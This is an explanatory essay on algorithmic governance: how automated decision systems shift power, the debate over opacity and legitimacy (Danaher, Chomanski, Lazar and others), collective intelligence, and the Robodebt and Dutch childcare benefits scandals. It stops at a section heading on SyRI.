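# Algorithmic governance, power and collective intelligence: when algorithms spread power and when they hide it

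## What is algorithmic governance, and what does it mean to shift power?

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer procedures to make, shape or carry out decisions that bind people. A tax office does this when a scoring program picks which returns inspectors will examine, and a social network does it when software removes a post before any employee has read it. *Algorithmic governance* (Gritsenko and Wood, 2022) uses the legal scholar Karen Yeung's definition of an algorithm as an encoded procedure that solves a problem by turning input data into a desired output. That definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, so it includes even a ten-line program that compares two numbers.

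Sociologists since Max Weber have described the modern state as something like a factory, with divided tasks and specialised roles. *Algorithmic governance* (2017), an earlier paper with the same title by Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, treats present systems as a continuation of that trend, different only in being faster, larger and present in more of daily life. The sociologist A. Aneesh did fieldwork among programmers in India who worked for American software firms, and found that program code organised their work more than any chain of managers did. He called this algocracy. The legal philosopher John Danaher uses the word for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions.

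### Written rules and learned models

For some algorithms, a programmer writes every rule in advance. The software behind a speed camera might have just one rule, which is to issue a notice if the measured speed exceeds the limit by more than a set margin. Anyone who knows the rule and the measurement can work out the result.

Other algorithms are learned models, whose rules a computer derives from data. No one can spell out which patterns of pixels amount to a phone in a driver's hand, so developers collect and label many photographs, then run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. People still make the choices that a programmer would once have written into readable code, but they now make them partly by selecting photographs, labelling them and deciding how to measure error. Outsiders have a harder time finding choices made this way.

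Danaher and colleagues report that most legal and ethical writers divide the work of such a system into four stages: collecting data, processing it, using the output, and learning from the results. Phone-detection cameras in the Australian state of Queensland, first deployed by the state's transport department in July 2021, illustrate these stages. The cameras collect data by photographing drivers. An image-recognition model then processes the pictures and flags those that seem to show a phone or an unfastened seatbelt. In the third stage, people review the flagged pictures before the state issues a fine. In the fourth, an operator of such a system can use the reviewers' decisions to correct the model so that it produces fewer false alarms.

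The American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale borrowed a military distinction to describe where people stand in this sequence. A human *in* the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A system with humans *off* the loop runs without approval or supervision. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, the Queensland model reduced the number of cases needing human review by 98 percent, so the right label depends on the photograph. A person is in the loop for photographs the model flags, but not for those it screens out, unless someone samples them. If the model screens out a photograph of an offence and nobody checks it, the record of fines will show no trace of the mistake.

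### Five questions about power

"Power" is too loose a word to check against evidence. It is easier to study as a set of questions that can each be answered from documents, contracts or observed practice.

1. Who sets the objective, meaning the quantity or goal that the algorithm's makers build it to achieve? On social media, as an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes, platform engineers decide what counts as "relevant" to a user. Most platforms settle on engagement (likes, replies, watch time) because it stands in for their commercial goals.
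2. Who decides the single case? An official with discretion can decide it by personal judgement. Software may take over that decision, or only prepare it.
3. Who knows how the system works? Opacity is the condition in which people cannot find out or understand how a decision came about.
4. Who can challenge the result? Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to dispute a decision and get it changed. An appeal that costs more than the fine gives them little of it.
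5. Who can change or stop the system? This is usually the operator, the organisation that runs the algorithm, though a contractor, a court or a legislature may share the power or hold a veto.

The answers can differ within a single system. In Queensland, human reviewers have real influence over individual cases because they can reject a bad photograph. Yet the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that an external vendor manages the camera system and that the transport department had not done a dedicated ethical risk assessment of it, although the state's policy on such assessments was by then a year old. The department also lacked a full view of the AI systems it was using, and it had yet to find out whether the safeguards around the reviewers were complete and effective.

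### Compared with what?

Showing that an algorithm has shifted power requires not just a thorough description of it but a comparison with the arrangement it replaced, including that arrangement's faults. An opaque scoring program may look better than the officials it replaced if they never explained their decisions, even though it looks bad compared with an ideal official who explains every one.

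Police officers used to enforce speed limits by standing at the roadside, choosing which cars to stop, questioning the drivers and passing on the cases. Gritsenko and Wood, drawing on a 2008 study of traffic enforcement in Europe, describe how software in Britain now reads number plates and checks the records. The car's registered keeper receives a fixed penalty notice by post, which they liken to an invoice, and can contest it in court. Cases that police officers bring themselves go through the courts from the start. In Cyprus, the authorities present their evidence only if the driver disputes the fine.

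So the officer has lost discretion, but the driver has not necessarily gained it. The driver no longer depends on an officer's mood or prejudice, but has also lost the chance to explain at the roadside and must now take the first step to get a hearing. The people who choose the camera sites and how far over the limit drivers can go decide thousands of cases in advance.

Gritsenko and Wood make the same before-and-after comparison for two other problems. Facebook and Twitter used to act on disinformation mostly after users had reported it and an in-house team had reviewed the case. From about 2015, they wrote more of their standards into the software that filters and ranks posts. People who needed a lift or a spare bed used to ask friends, relatives and colleagues, who helped because they expected help in return. Uber's software matches strangers, sets the price and offers a star rating in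 place of personal trust.

In all three cases the algorithms made coordination more efficient and narrowed the discretion of those who had governed case by case. Power moved to whoever fixes the available options at the design stage. The reason is technical as well as organisational, since a person who meets a strange case can revise the criteria while thinking it through, whereas a learned model changes only after it has received feedback or more training data. The change was largest in the sharing of rides and accommodation, which began as the most cooperative of the three arrangements but came under the control of platform operators.

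Gritsenko and Wood chose these cases as typical of three styles of governing (command by the state, self-regulation by an industry, and cooperation) and relied on existing research, so they cannot say how often the pattern holds. They also go too far when they suggest, using Facebook as an example, that filtering software has escaped even the control of the companies that run it. Facebook answered its critics by rewriting its ranking rules to favour posts from friends and family over advertisers' content. Its moderators had less say over single posts, but the company still controlled the rule that governs all of them. "Less discretion" is therefore an incomplete description of what an algorithm does, because discretion over cases can shrink while a smaller group of people keeps its discretion over the rules.

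### When groups judge better than their members

Designers can also use algorithms to give large numbers of people a part in decisions. One argument for doing so is that everyone affected deserves a voice. Another is that large groups can make more accurate decisions. This argument depends on collective intelligence, the ability of a group to reach better judgements together than its members would alone. Aristotle compared the many to a feast to which everyone contributes, which can be better than a dinner paid for by one person.

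Groups do not have this ability automatically. Boucher, Hallin and colleagues (2023), in *Key defining concepts*, list the conditions that the journalist James Surowiecki proposed in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). Members should judge independently, hold diverse opinions, draw on information from different places and have some trust in one another. The group also needs a fair and accurate aggregation rule, a fixed method for turning many votes, ratings or rankings into one result.

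A small calculation shows why diversity belongs on the list. Suppose the true value of something is 100, and two people guess 80 and 130. They are off by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, is off by only 5. Now let them guess 120 and 130. Each is exactly as far from the truth as before, yet the average is 125. The general relation is an identity, the diversity prediction theorem:

(group's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − average of (distances from the group's mean guess)²

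In both examples the average squared individual error is 650. The spread of the guesses reduces this by 625 in the first example but by only 25 in the second, because errors cancel only when they are in opposite directions.

For votes between two options the classic result comes from the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, one option must be correct by some standard outside the vote. Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, *p* is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is then

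P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) counts the ways to pick the k voters who are right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, P is about 98%. The reason is the one that makes casinos profitable. As the number of voters grows, the share of correct votes settles ever closer to 60%, and a slide below half becomes a freak event. The theorem is no friend of crowds as such, though. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic leaves the majority of 101 right about 2% of the time.

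Real voters usually violate the theorem's assumption that their errors are independent. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent, because they have read the same witness statement or the same newspaper. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. In the remaining case the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. Individual accuracy still averages 60%, and each person votes independently given the evidence.

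| Voters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 75% |

The larger group is still more likely to be right, but adding voters cannot raise its accuracy above 75%, the share of cases in which the evidence is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the corresponding lesson about democracy, that bigger groups are plausibly more reliable but the claim that huge ones are infallible is untenable.

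Software that selects what everybody reads before they vote is a shared source of error, and it gives power to whoever sets its objective, who can tilt the outcome without casting a vote or touching the count. This influence need not be harmful. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes an experiment in which paid online workers forecast political and other events in networks of 16, reading their neighbours' estimates and reasons over four rounds. Discussion made the collective forecast less accurate on average when the connections stayed fixed, but more accurate when an algorithm exposed people in the middle of the range to the views at its edges. The algorithm had access only to the distribution of opinions, not to the right answers. The essay acknowledges that paid workers in small networks are very different from an electorate, but the result shows that the choice of who hears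 whom can change what a group concludes.

### The Galway workshop and three sources of opacity

In March 2016 Danaher and colleagues used a collective-intelligence method to study algorithmic governance. They brought 15 participants from fields ranging from law and philosophy to computer science to a workshop in Galway, Ireland, and asked them to identify barriers to legitimate and effective algorithmic governance. The participants wrote their answers alone and emailed them before the workshop. Three coders compared the answers in pairs and sorted 57 barriers into 12 categories, including naive enthusiasm for technology, weak technical skills in the public service, and the pull of commercial interests. The difficulty of working across disciplines was a further challenge.

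The participants wrote their answers alone, which kept the answers independent, and their mix of disciplines added some diversity. But 14 of the 15 worked in universities at the time, and the organisers invited people for their expertise without seeking out members of the minorities whom biased systems may harm most, a gap they acknowledge. Condorcet's theorem does not support the resulting list of barriers either, because there is no outside fact to check it against. The list is best read as a careful inventory of what well-informed academics worried about in 2016.

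Opacity was one of those worries. The participants pointed to poor understanding among the public and in government, opacity that is "intrinsic" to the systems, and opacity that somebody has "manufactured". Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, drew a similar division the same year in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. Burrell's first source of opacity is deliberate secrecy, as when a company guards its code from competitors or an agency fears that people will game the rules. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most of the people the code affects cannot read it even if it is public. The third is the complexity of learned models. Even an expert with full access may be unable to turn the interactions among a model's many internal numbers into reasons a person could follow.

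Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a driver who cannot read code can rely on an independent specialist who does. Neither step deals with complexity. A one-line speeding rule may be secret, or baffling to a layperson, but an expert who sees it can understand it. The model used to detect phones in Queensland's photographs can be opaque in all three ways. Danaher questions whether public decisions by algorithm can be legitimate because of the opacity that disclosure and expert help do not remove.

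## Does government by algorithms that people cannot understand lose legitimacy?

A state that taxes, fines and imprisons people claims the right to do so as well as the means. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the property that coercive public decision-making must have to hold rightful authority over people.

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
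2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimate public decision-making.

The argument applies even if algorithms decide well. Philosophers disagree about whether results or procedures make a decision legitimate, and Danaher thinks both count. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat a witness whenever that led to a more accurate verdict, while a purely procedural view would excuse a plainly disastrous ruling that followed a respectful hearing. On the mixed view, when a tax agency's software catches more evaders, that gain has to be weighed against any harm to the agency's procedures.

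### An argument borrowed from the case against rule by experts

The model for this is an argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, which the political philosopher David Estlund presents as a threat and rejects. If some political outcomes are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote, and one group of people is better than the rest at finding them, then decisions would seem more legitimate with that group in charge. In his view, a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can grasp and accept, and superior knowledge doesn't guarantee such reasons. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) recalls Estlund's name for the mistake of thinking that expertise gives someone authority over others, the "expert/boss fallacy".

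Danaher applies the same objection to software as to experts. Officials are tempted to defer to software because it is faster and more accurate, but the people it affects may get no reasons they can follow. Estlund had in mind a stable elite with power over everything, so Danaher needs a broader definition of epistocracy. Following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, he includes any case in which a society favours some decision-makers because they know more, even for one narrow task. The argument therefore covers an agency that defers to a model only on tax audits.

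Danaher also separates this worry from an older one about hiddenness, the covert collection and use of personal data without consent. Courts have acted on that privacy complaint. In 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years. But a taxpayer who willingly hands over every record may still be unable to understand why a model chose one return for audit. Danaher reserves "opacity" for this incomprehensibility.

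The main illustration is Amazon's warehouses, where "chaotic storage" software gives each item a barcode and sends it to whichever shelf has room. Unrelated products sit side by side, whereas a person stocking the shelves would put books with books. Workers know the system's purpose, but they need its directions to find anything. Danaher fears that public administration will become similarly hard to understand, starting with systems that are easy to follow and adding others until nobody can follow the whole.

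Danaher argues that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not every detail of the code. He therefore disagrees that the warehouse workers' level of understanding is enough. Taxpayers with that level of understanding could know that a program looks for likely evaders without knowing what triggers an audit. Danaher doesn't specify how much citizens must understand beyond a program's general purpose, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

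Secrecy and the complexity of learned models make it hard to build systems that people can understand. Danaher also points out that programmers build new algorithms on top of old ones until only the combination produces the result. These difficulties are serious, but they don't apply to every algorithm. The one-line rule in a speed camera, for example, is easier to understand than a police officer's hunch. The second premise is therefore a forecast about which systems governments will choose.

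### Why Danaher rejects both resistance and easy fixes

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise such systems and even sabotage them. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere and people stop noticing it. Danaher also thinks it would sacrifice too many benefits, since understaffed tax agencies need help finding patterns in financial records, and statistical predictions have beaten human experts in some fields. Officials are also biased, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' intuition. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into the code, but takes it as a reason not to assume that the human procedure is fairer. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) likewise holds that a state fails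 the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes.

The alternative is to keep the algorithms and find a way to keep people involved. The most familiar proposal is human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions. But a reviewer can't second-guess a model nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable models, citizens and courts would still rely on specialists to explain them, which brings back rule by experts.

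Danaher then considers whether improving citizens' abilities could help them understand the algorithms. Drugs or implants that raised people's mental abilities might narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts, but not the gap between people and a system that sorts billions of data points. Wearable cameras would let citizens watch officials (sousveillance), but the footage wouldn't explain how an algorithm reached its result. Personal software assistants look more promising, but companies and governments hold the large datasets, and most people would depend on somebody else to build their assistant. Danaher also points to the teams of humans and computers that played the best chess at the time. Top-ranked players could be a handicap to these teams because they overruled the computer too readily. If the people who defer most to the computer make the best partners, working with it doesn't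 restore human understanding. Merging human minds with computers might, but Danaher regards that as speculative and wonders whether citizens would still be individuals afterwards.

Danaher thinks the most viable answer is to combine law with enhancement. The law would exclude models that the best human experts can't understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to the experts' level of understanding. He is pessimistic about achieving that enhancement in time.

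This standard is very demanding. Review by specialists fails it because citizens would still have to trust the specialists, yet people already trust lawyers, doctors and auditors to explain decisions that affect them. Danaher admits this but calls such trust a compromise to overcome if possible, and adds that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Even if it does, human review preserves more legitimacy than Danaher allows, provided that trusting a competent and independent adviser is acceptable in the rest of government.

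### What voters and officials actually know

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) first strengthens the case that algorithms people cannot understand undermine legitimacy. Suppose a town must consult its residents before changing a law, but holds the meeting at a place they can reach only by helicopter. Everybody may attend, but the consultation is a sham. Similarly, an algorithm is not meaningfully open to people if they would need years of costly study to understand it. Few will make the effort, because one informed vote changes almost nothing. This is probably why participation didn't rise when some cities tried to involve residents in planning through mapping software. People subject to child-protection or pre-trial detention systems are often poor, so those with the most at stake may be least able to afford the study.

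The second half of the paper applies the same realism to officials. Chomanski imagines a queen, Oona, who judges criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence and explains her reasons accurately, but a realistic one is harsher when hungry and considers her standing with the nobles. She then gains an adviser who never explains anything but, according to trustworthy auditors, makes her verdicts more accurate. Most people would welcome the adviser. They would also welcome it if Oona's own judgement improved through experience that she couldn't put into words. Chomanski concludes that they should also accept her deferring to the adviser whenever the two disagree, provided this is equally accurate.

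Real judges resemble the second Oona. Chomanski cites a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, who found that judges' stated reasons are poor guides to what influences their sentences. In one study they covered, judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community when setting bail, but their decisions followed the prosecutors' recommendations. Voters mostly don't know how government reaches its decisions, with or without algorithms. So they have little understanding to lose, and Chomanski thinks the question should be whether algorithms improve outcomes.

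This evidence seriously weakens the idea that human government is transparent, but the reasons officials give are still useful. Even if a judge's written reason is false, an appeal court can test it and overturn the ruling if it fails. Most citizens never read a judgment, but a journalist or an opposition politician can read it for them. When a decision comes from a model that nobody can interpret, no one can examine the reasoning on their behalf.

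Oona's story also depends on auditors who know who was guilty. Real auditors can see whether a defendant on bail returned to court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. This matters for any defence of algorithms based on their record. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, so people don't need to understand its reasoning. As Rost points out, Raz confined this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. Rost is mainly concerned with a hypothetical superintelligence, a system so much more capable than any human that people might be unable to assess its record at all. Rost argues that this would require new theories of legitimacy, since existing ones assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Present tax and bail tools pose a more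 ordinary problem, because governments can measure much of what the tools do. Where governments can't measure this, they shouldn't appeal to a record of success.

### The right comparison includes the whole bureaucracy

Chomanski's evidence favours opaque models when they are compared with real officials rather than the ideal queen. Software puts decisions out of public reach, but privatisation arguably does too, as *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* acknowledges.

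Officials' thinking is opaque too, but The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes public institutions as places where officials with different views and incentives contest decisions, and treats this friction as a protection against concentrated power. If an order needs a thousand officials to carry it out, any of them can refuse, but a program's settings may be changed without anyone refusing. Officials also make somewhat different errors, while a single model repeats the same error in every office that uses it, much as voters who rely on one misleading newspaper make the same mistake.

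Officials who are independent enough to refuse unjust orders can also harm people by ignoring fair rules out of prejudice. The comparison should therefore be between officials with their colleagues, supervisors and appeal courts, and a model with its reviewers, auditors and appeal procedures.

### Is incomprehension itself the wrong?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government loses legitimacy because it leads to breaches of rulers' obligations to the public and of the public's rights, not because of the opacity itself. Algorithms, however, don't seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards of legitimacy made for human rulers have less force against algorithmic ones, and that opponents of algocracy must find a new basis for their case.

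The first half of this is useful because it points to identifiable harms, such as a person losing money without being able to contest the decision. The second half is convincing only if the algorithm is the ruler. A transport department that uses a model to find phones in photographs still has all its duties to drivers. Engin and colleagues would make keeping such duties a condition of using algorithms at all. They argue for a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however good the system's output.

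If opacity matters because it leads officials to breach their duties, how much it matters depends on what those duties are. The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2019 that agencies can use machine learning and still meet existing legal standards, which don't require an intuitive link between each input and the decision. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency* (2025), accepts their point about due process but thinks a democracy should meet a higher standard than the law requires.

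Pamuk's best example is the formula the British government used to assign school-leaving grades after cancelling exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The formula combined each school's past results with a ranking of its current students. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. By Pamuk's account the formula broke no law. The education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate by race, sex or any other protected category. The public still condemned it for favouring private schools, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned. People had written this formula and could read it, so the case shows that a lawful, readable algorithm can fail politically, but not that incomprehensible algorithms are illegitimate.

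Pamuk does not think publishing more technical detail is enough either, because it mostly empowers the experts who can interpret it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the model it uses to score reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Researchers studied the model and disagreed about whether it was biased, and the disagreement never reached a democratic forum that could resolve it. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole in public by explaining why it pursues its objective, how well its makers trained it for that objective, and who gains and loses from its use. She also wants officials to face consequences if their answers are bad.

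Officials can answer these questions without tracing how a model made any single prediction, so Pamuk's proposal removes part of the difficulty Danaher raises. It does less for a parent whom the Allegheny model has wrongly scored as dangerous, because that parent needs someone to find the error in their case, which even a good public defence of the system's purpose won't do.

Binns and Pamuk disagree about who should decide what counts as a good justification. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, starts from the premise that citizens can't be expected to accept algorithmic outputs based on standards they may reasonably reject. Pamuk replies that a test of what ideally reasonable people would accept leaves actual people with nothing to decide, and would let them argue about what counts as a good justification through hearings, protests, the press and elections.

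### Lazar on platforms that govern

These arguments mostly concern states that use software to make decisions. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) starts with the systems people use to deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and chatbots. Lazar calls them algorithmic intermediaries because they connect people and shape what passes between them. A model used to advise a judge on bail isn't one, since it informs a decision but doesn't mediate communication between people.

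The operators of intermediaries have power *over* users, whom they can promote, demote or ban. They also affect power *between* users, for instance by giving some people the means to harass or deceive others. Over time, they exercise power *through* these relationships, shaping larger structures such as markets and political debate.

Lazar compares ordinary law to the banks of a river and an intermediary to the bonds between the water's molecules. Law punishes people who do what it forbids, while an intermediary can make the act impossible. In Meta's virtual world Horizon, for example, the software prevents users from groping an avatar by giving it a boundary that others can't cross. This kind of power reaches as widely as a law or a social norm, but the intermediary's operator can change how it works overnight. Mark Zuckerberg could change what billions of people saw by deciding to alter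 Facebook's News Feed.

Lazar doesn't want to abolish such power. People won't give up the services, and somebody has to stop users from preying on one another. But good results alone can't justify governing people. The justification has three parts:

- **What is the power for?** It must serve justified ends. Lazar judges these by individual liberty, equal standing between people, and a community's ability to shape its own shared life.
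- **How does the operator use it?** The governed need to be able to influence the rules, see how the operator applies them, demand consistency, hold the operator to account and, if all that fails, resist.
- **Who holds it?** The right to govern must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

Lazar finds that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, often decides reasonably and follows impeccable procedures. Yet the board lacks the authority to govern because it exists by Facebook's choice. Any global platform would have difficulty establishing that authority, because its users live under many governments and it is unclear which community should grant it.

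Lazar also gives a different reason why rule that people can't understand is dangerous. Law has to be public to work well, because people can't follow rules they have never heard of. It also leaves them able to disobey, and so to protest. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" because they are by-products of how law operates. Software that blocks an act can work without people knowing the rule or being able to disobey it. On this view, the main loss is the public's ability to limit its rulers, which is more concrete than each citizen's failure to follow a calculation.

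Pamuk objects that Lazar's procedural standards resemble a legal checklist, and that the British grading formula would have passed it. The objection is weaker against *Governing the Algorithmic City*, where procedure is only one of the three tests and Lazar includes the ability to resist among its requirements.

### Which parts of the dispute evidence could settle

Whether algorithms reduce understanding is a factual question. Researchers could take a set of decisions by officials and a matching set by a model, give the affected people and their advisers the explanations available for each, and count how many wrong decisions they detect. Other studies could measure how much less accurate an interpretable model is than an opaque one on a particular task, or how often officials refuse improper orders. Chomanski's evidence on judges and voters is relevant, but it doesn't compare how well people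 can find errors in decisions by officials and by models.

No experiment can settle how many extra tax evaders an agency must catch to make up for one audit that nobody can explain, because people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the answer. The same is true of whether a lawyer's understanding is an adequate substitute for a citizen's own, and whether a well-run platform needs its users' authorisation.

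If a decision had no legitimacy unless the public understood it, much of human government would be illegitimate too. Chomanski suggests a weaker premise, that incomprehensibility counts against legitimacy without destroying it, and that the government bears the burden of justification. This version is easier to defend, and it would require an agency that wants to use an opaque model to show what the public gains from it and that somebody can still find and correct its mistakes.

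## How did automated benefit systems take power from the people they judged?

Welfare systems are a hard test of whether people can find and correct automated mistakes. A company that disputes a tax bill can hire an accountant and wait for the result, but someone who lives from one benefit payment to the next may be unable to pay the rent before an appeal begins. Australia and the Netherlands have both investigated failures in their automated benefit systems in unusual detail.

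### Robodebt's arithmetic

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover money from people it believed it had overpaid in benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, calculates most payments by the fortnight, so recipients report what they earned in each one. The tax office's records mostly give income by the year. A mismatch between the two can reasonably prompt an official to look more closely, but under Robodebt, software divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights, and Centrelink treated the average as what the person had earned.

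For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. The year's income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the false debt is A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850.

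The average is also A$1,000 too low for each fortnight the person worked, but that error doesn't cancel the first because they weren't claiming benefits then. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

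Before Robodebt, a Centrelink officer who noticed a mismatch could ask the employer for payroll records before claiming a debt. Under the scheme, the agency wrote to the recipient, who had to explain the difference and supply payslips or bank statements, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. If the person didn't reply or no longer had the papers, Centrelink used the average. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it, even though the agency could get the evidence far more easily.

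According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some people had more than one debt, and in 2020 the government identified about 470,000 to refund.

### Why a simple formula survived for four years

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division by 26, so its opacity had nothing to do with the complexity of learned models. The public couldn't see how little legal support the scheme had. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that the law did not allow debts based on averages, but nothing in the letters to recipients indicated this.

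Recipients could get their own debts cancelled on appeal, but they could not contest the formula used to calculate them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government avoided a public ruling by not appealing against them. Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one person's debt and left Centrelink free to send the same kind of demand to the next person.

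The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and a costly failure in human and economic terms. Holmes also recommended criminal or civil action against several people whose names remain sealed. The Goulburn Post reported that she rejected as untrue former prime minister Scott Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. She also found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked to get legal advice and close the scheme. Renee Leon, the head of his department, had told the inquiry that he at first dismissed her calls to end it.

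Publishing the formula would not have fixed this, because journalists and welfare groups had already worked out what was wrong with it. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it ran for three more years. It stopped only when a challenge reached a court whose ruling the government couldn't limit to one person. SBS reports that the Federal Court found averaging unlawful in 2019. That November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

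A class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people, recovered the money. A timeline in The Conversation lists the terms of the November 2020 settlement as A$751 million in repaid debts and A$112 million in interest. The claimants later concluded from the Royal Commission's findings that this was too little, and they appealed in September 2024 to bring new claims. The government agreed to a second settlement a year later. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) puts its total cost at A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

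The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the officials had no information about why an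 application had scored high, so they couldn't judge whether the suspicion made sense.

The model's scores influenced which families came under suspicion, but the financial damage came from the rules that officials applied next. If a parent had missed a signature or hadn't paid a small part of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The authority also denied normal repayment plans to parents it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent.

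Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Some families fell into poverty. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (June 2026) relayed a finding by the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each had received €30,000 or more, which the ministry won't reclaim. Drawing on seven people close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos, NRC also reported that senior officials and politicians had ignored repeated warnings.

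Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and about 60% received exactly that amount after a full assessment, the government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The budget for the whole operation is €11.3 billion. Like Robodebt's average, a flat minimum is a rough rule that gets many individual cases wrong. Its errors favour the citizen, so the treasury bears most of the cost, but NRC found that the extra cases also delayed help for people the state had actually harmed.

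By March 2026 the ministry had finished the full assessments, but many parents were still claiming for further losses. They can use the ministry's website or go to SGH, a foundation that listens to their story and works out the damage with them. Four in five choose SGH, even though it takes about three times as long. Wrongly accused families may have good reasons to prefer talking to a person over filling in another government form. In September 2026, Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed at least 675 to meet the government's deadline of the end of 2027.

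The state's liability is still growing. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from 3 December, cites a new judgment by the district court in The Hague. The children of an affected parent had sued, and the court held the state liable for the harm to them.

### Why a court struck down SyRI

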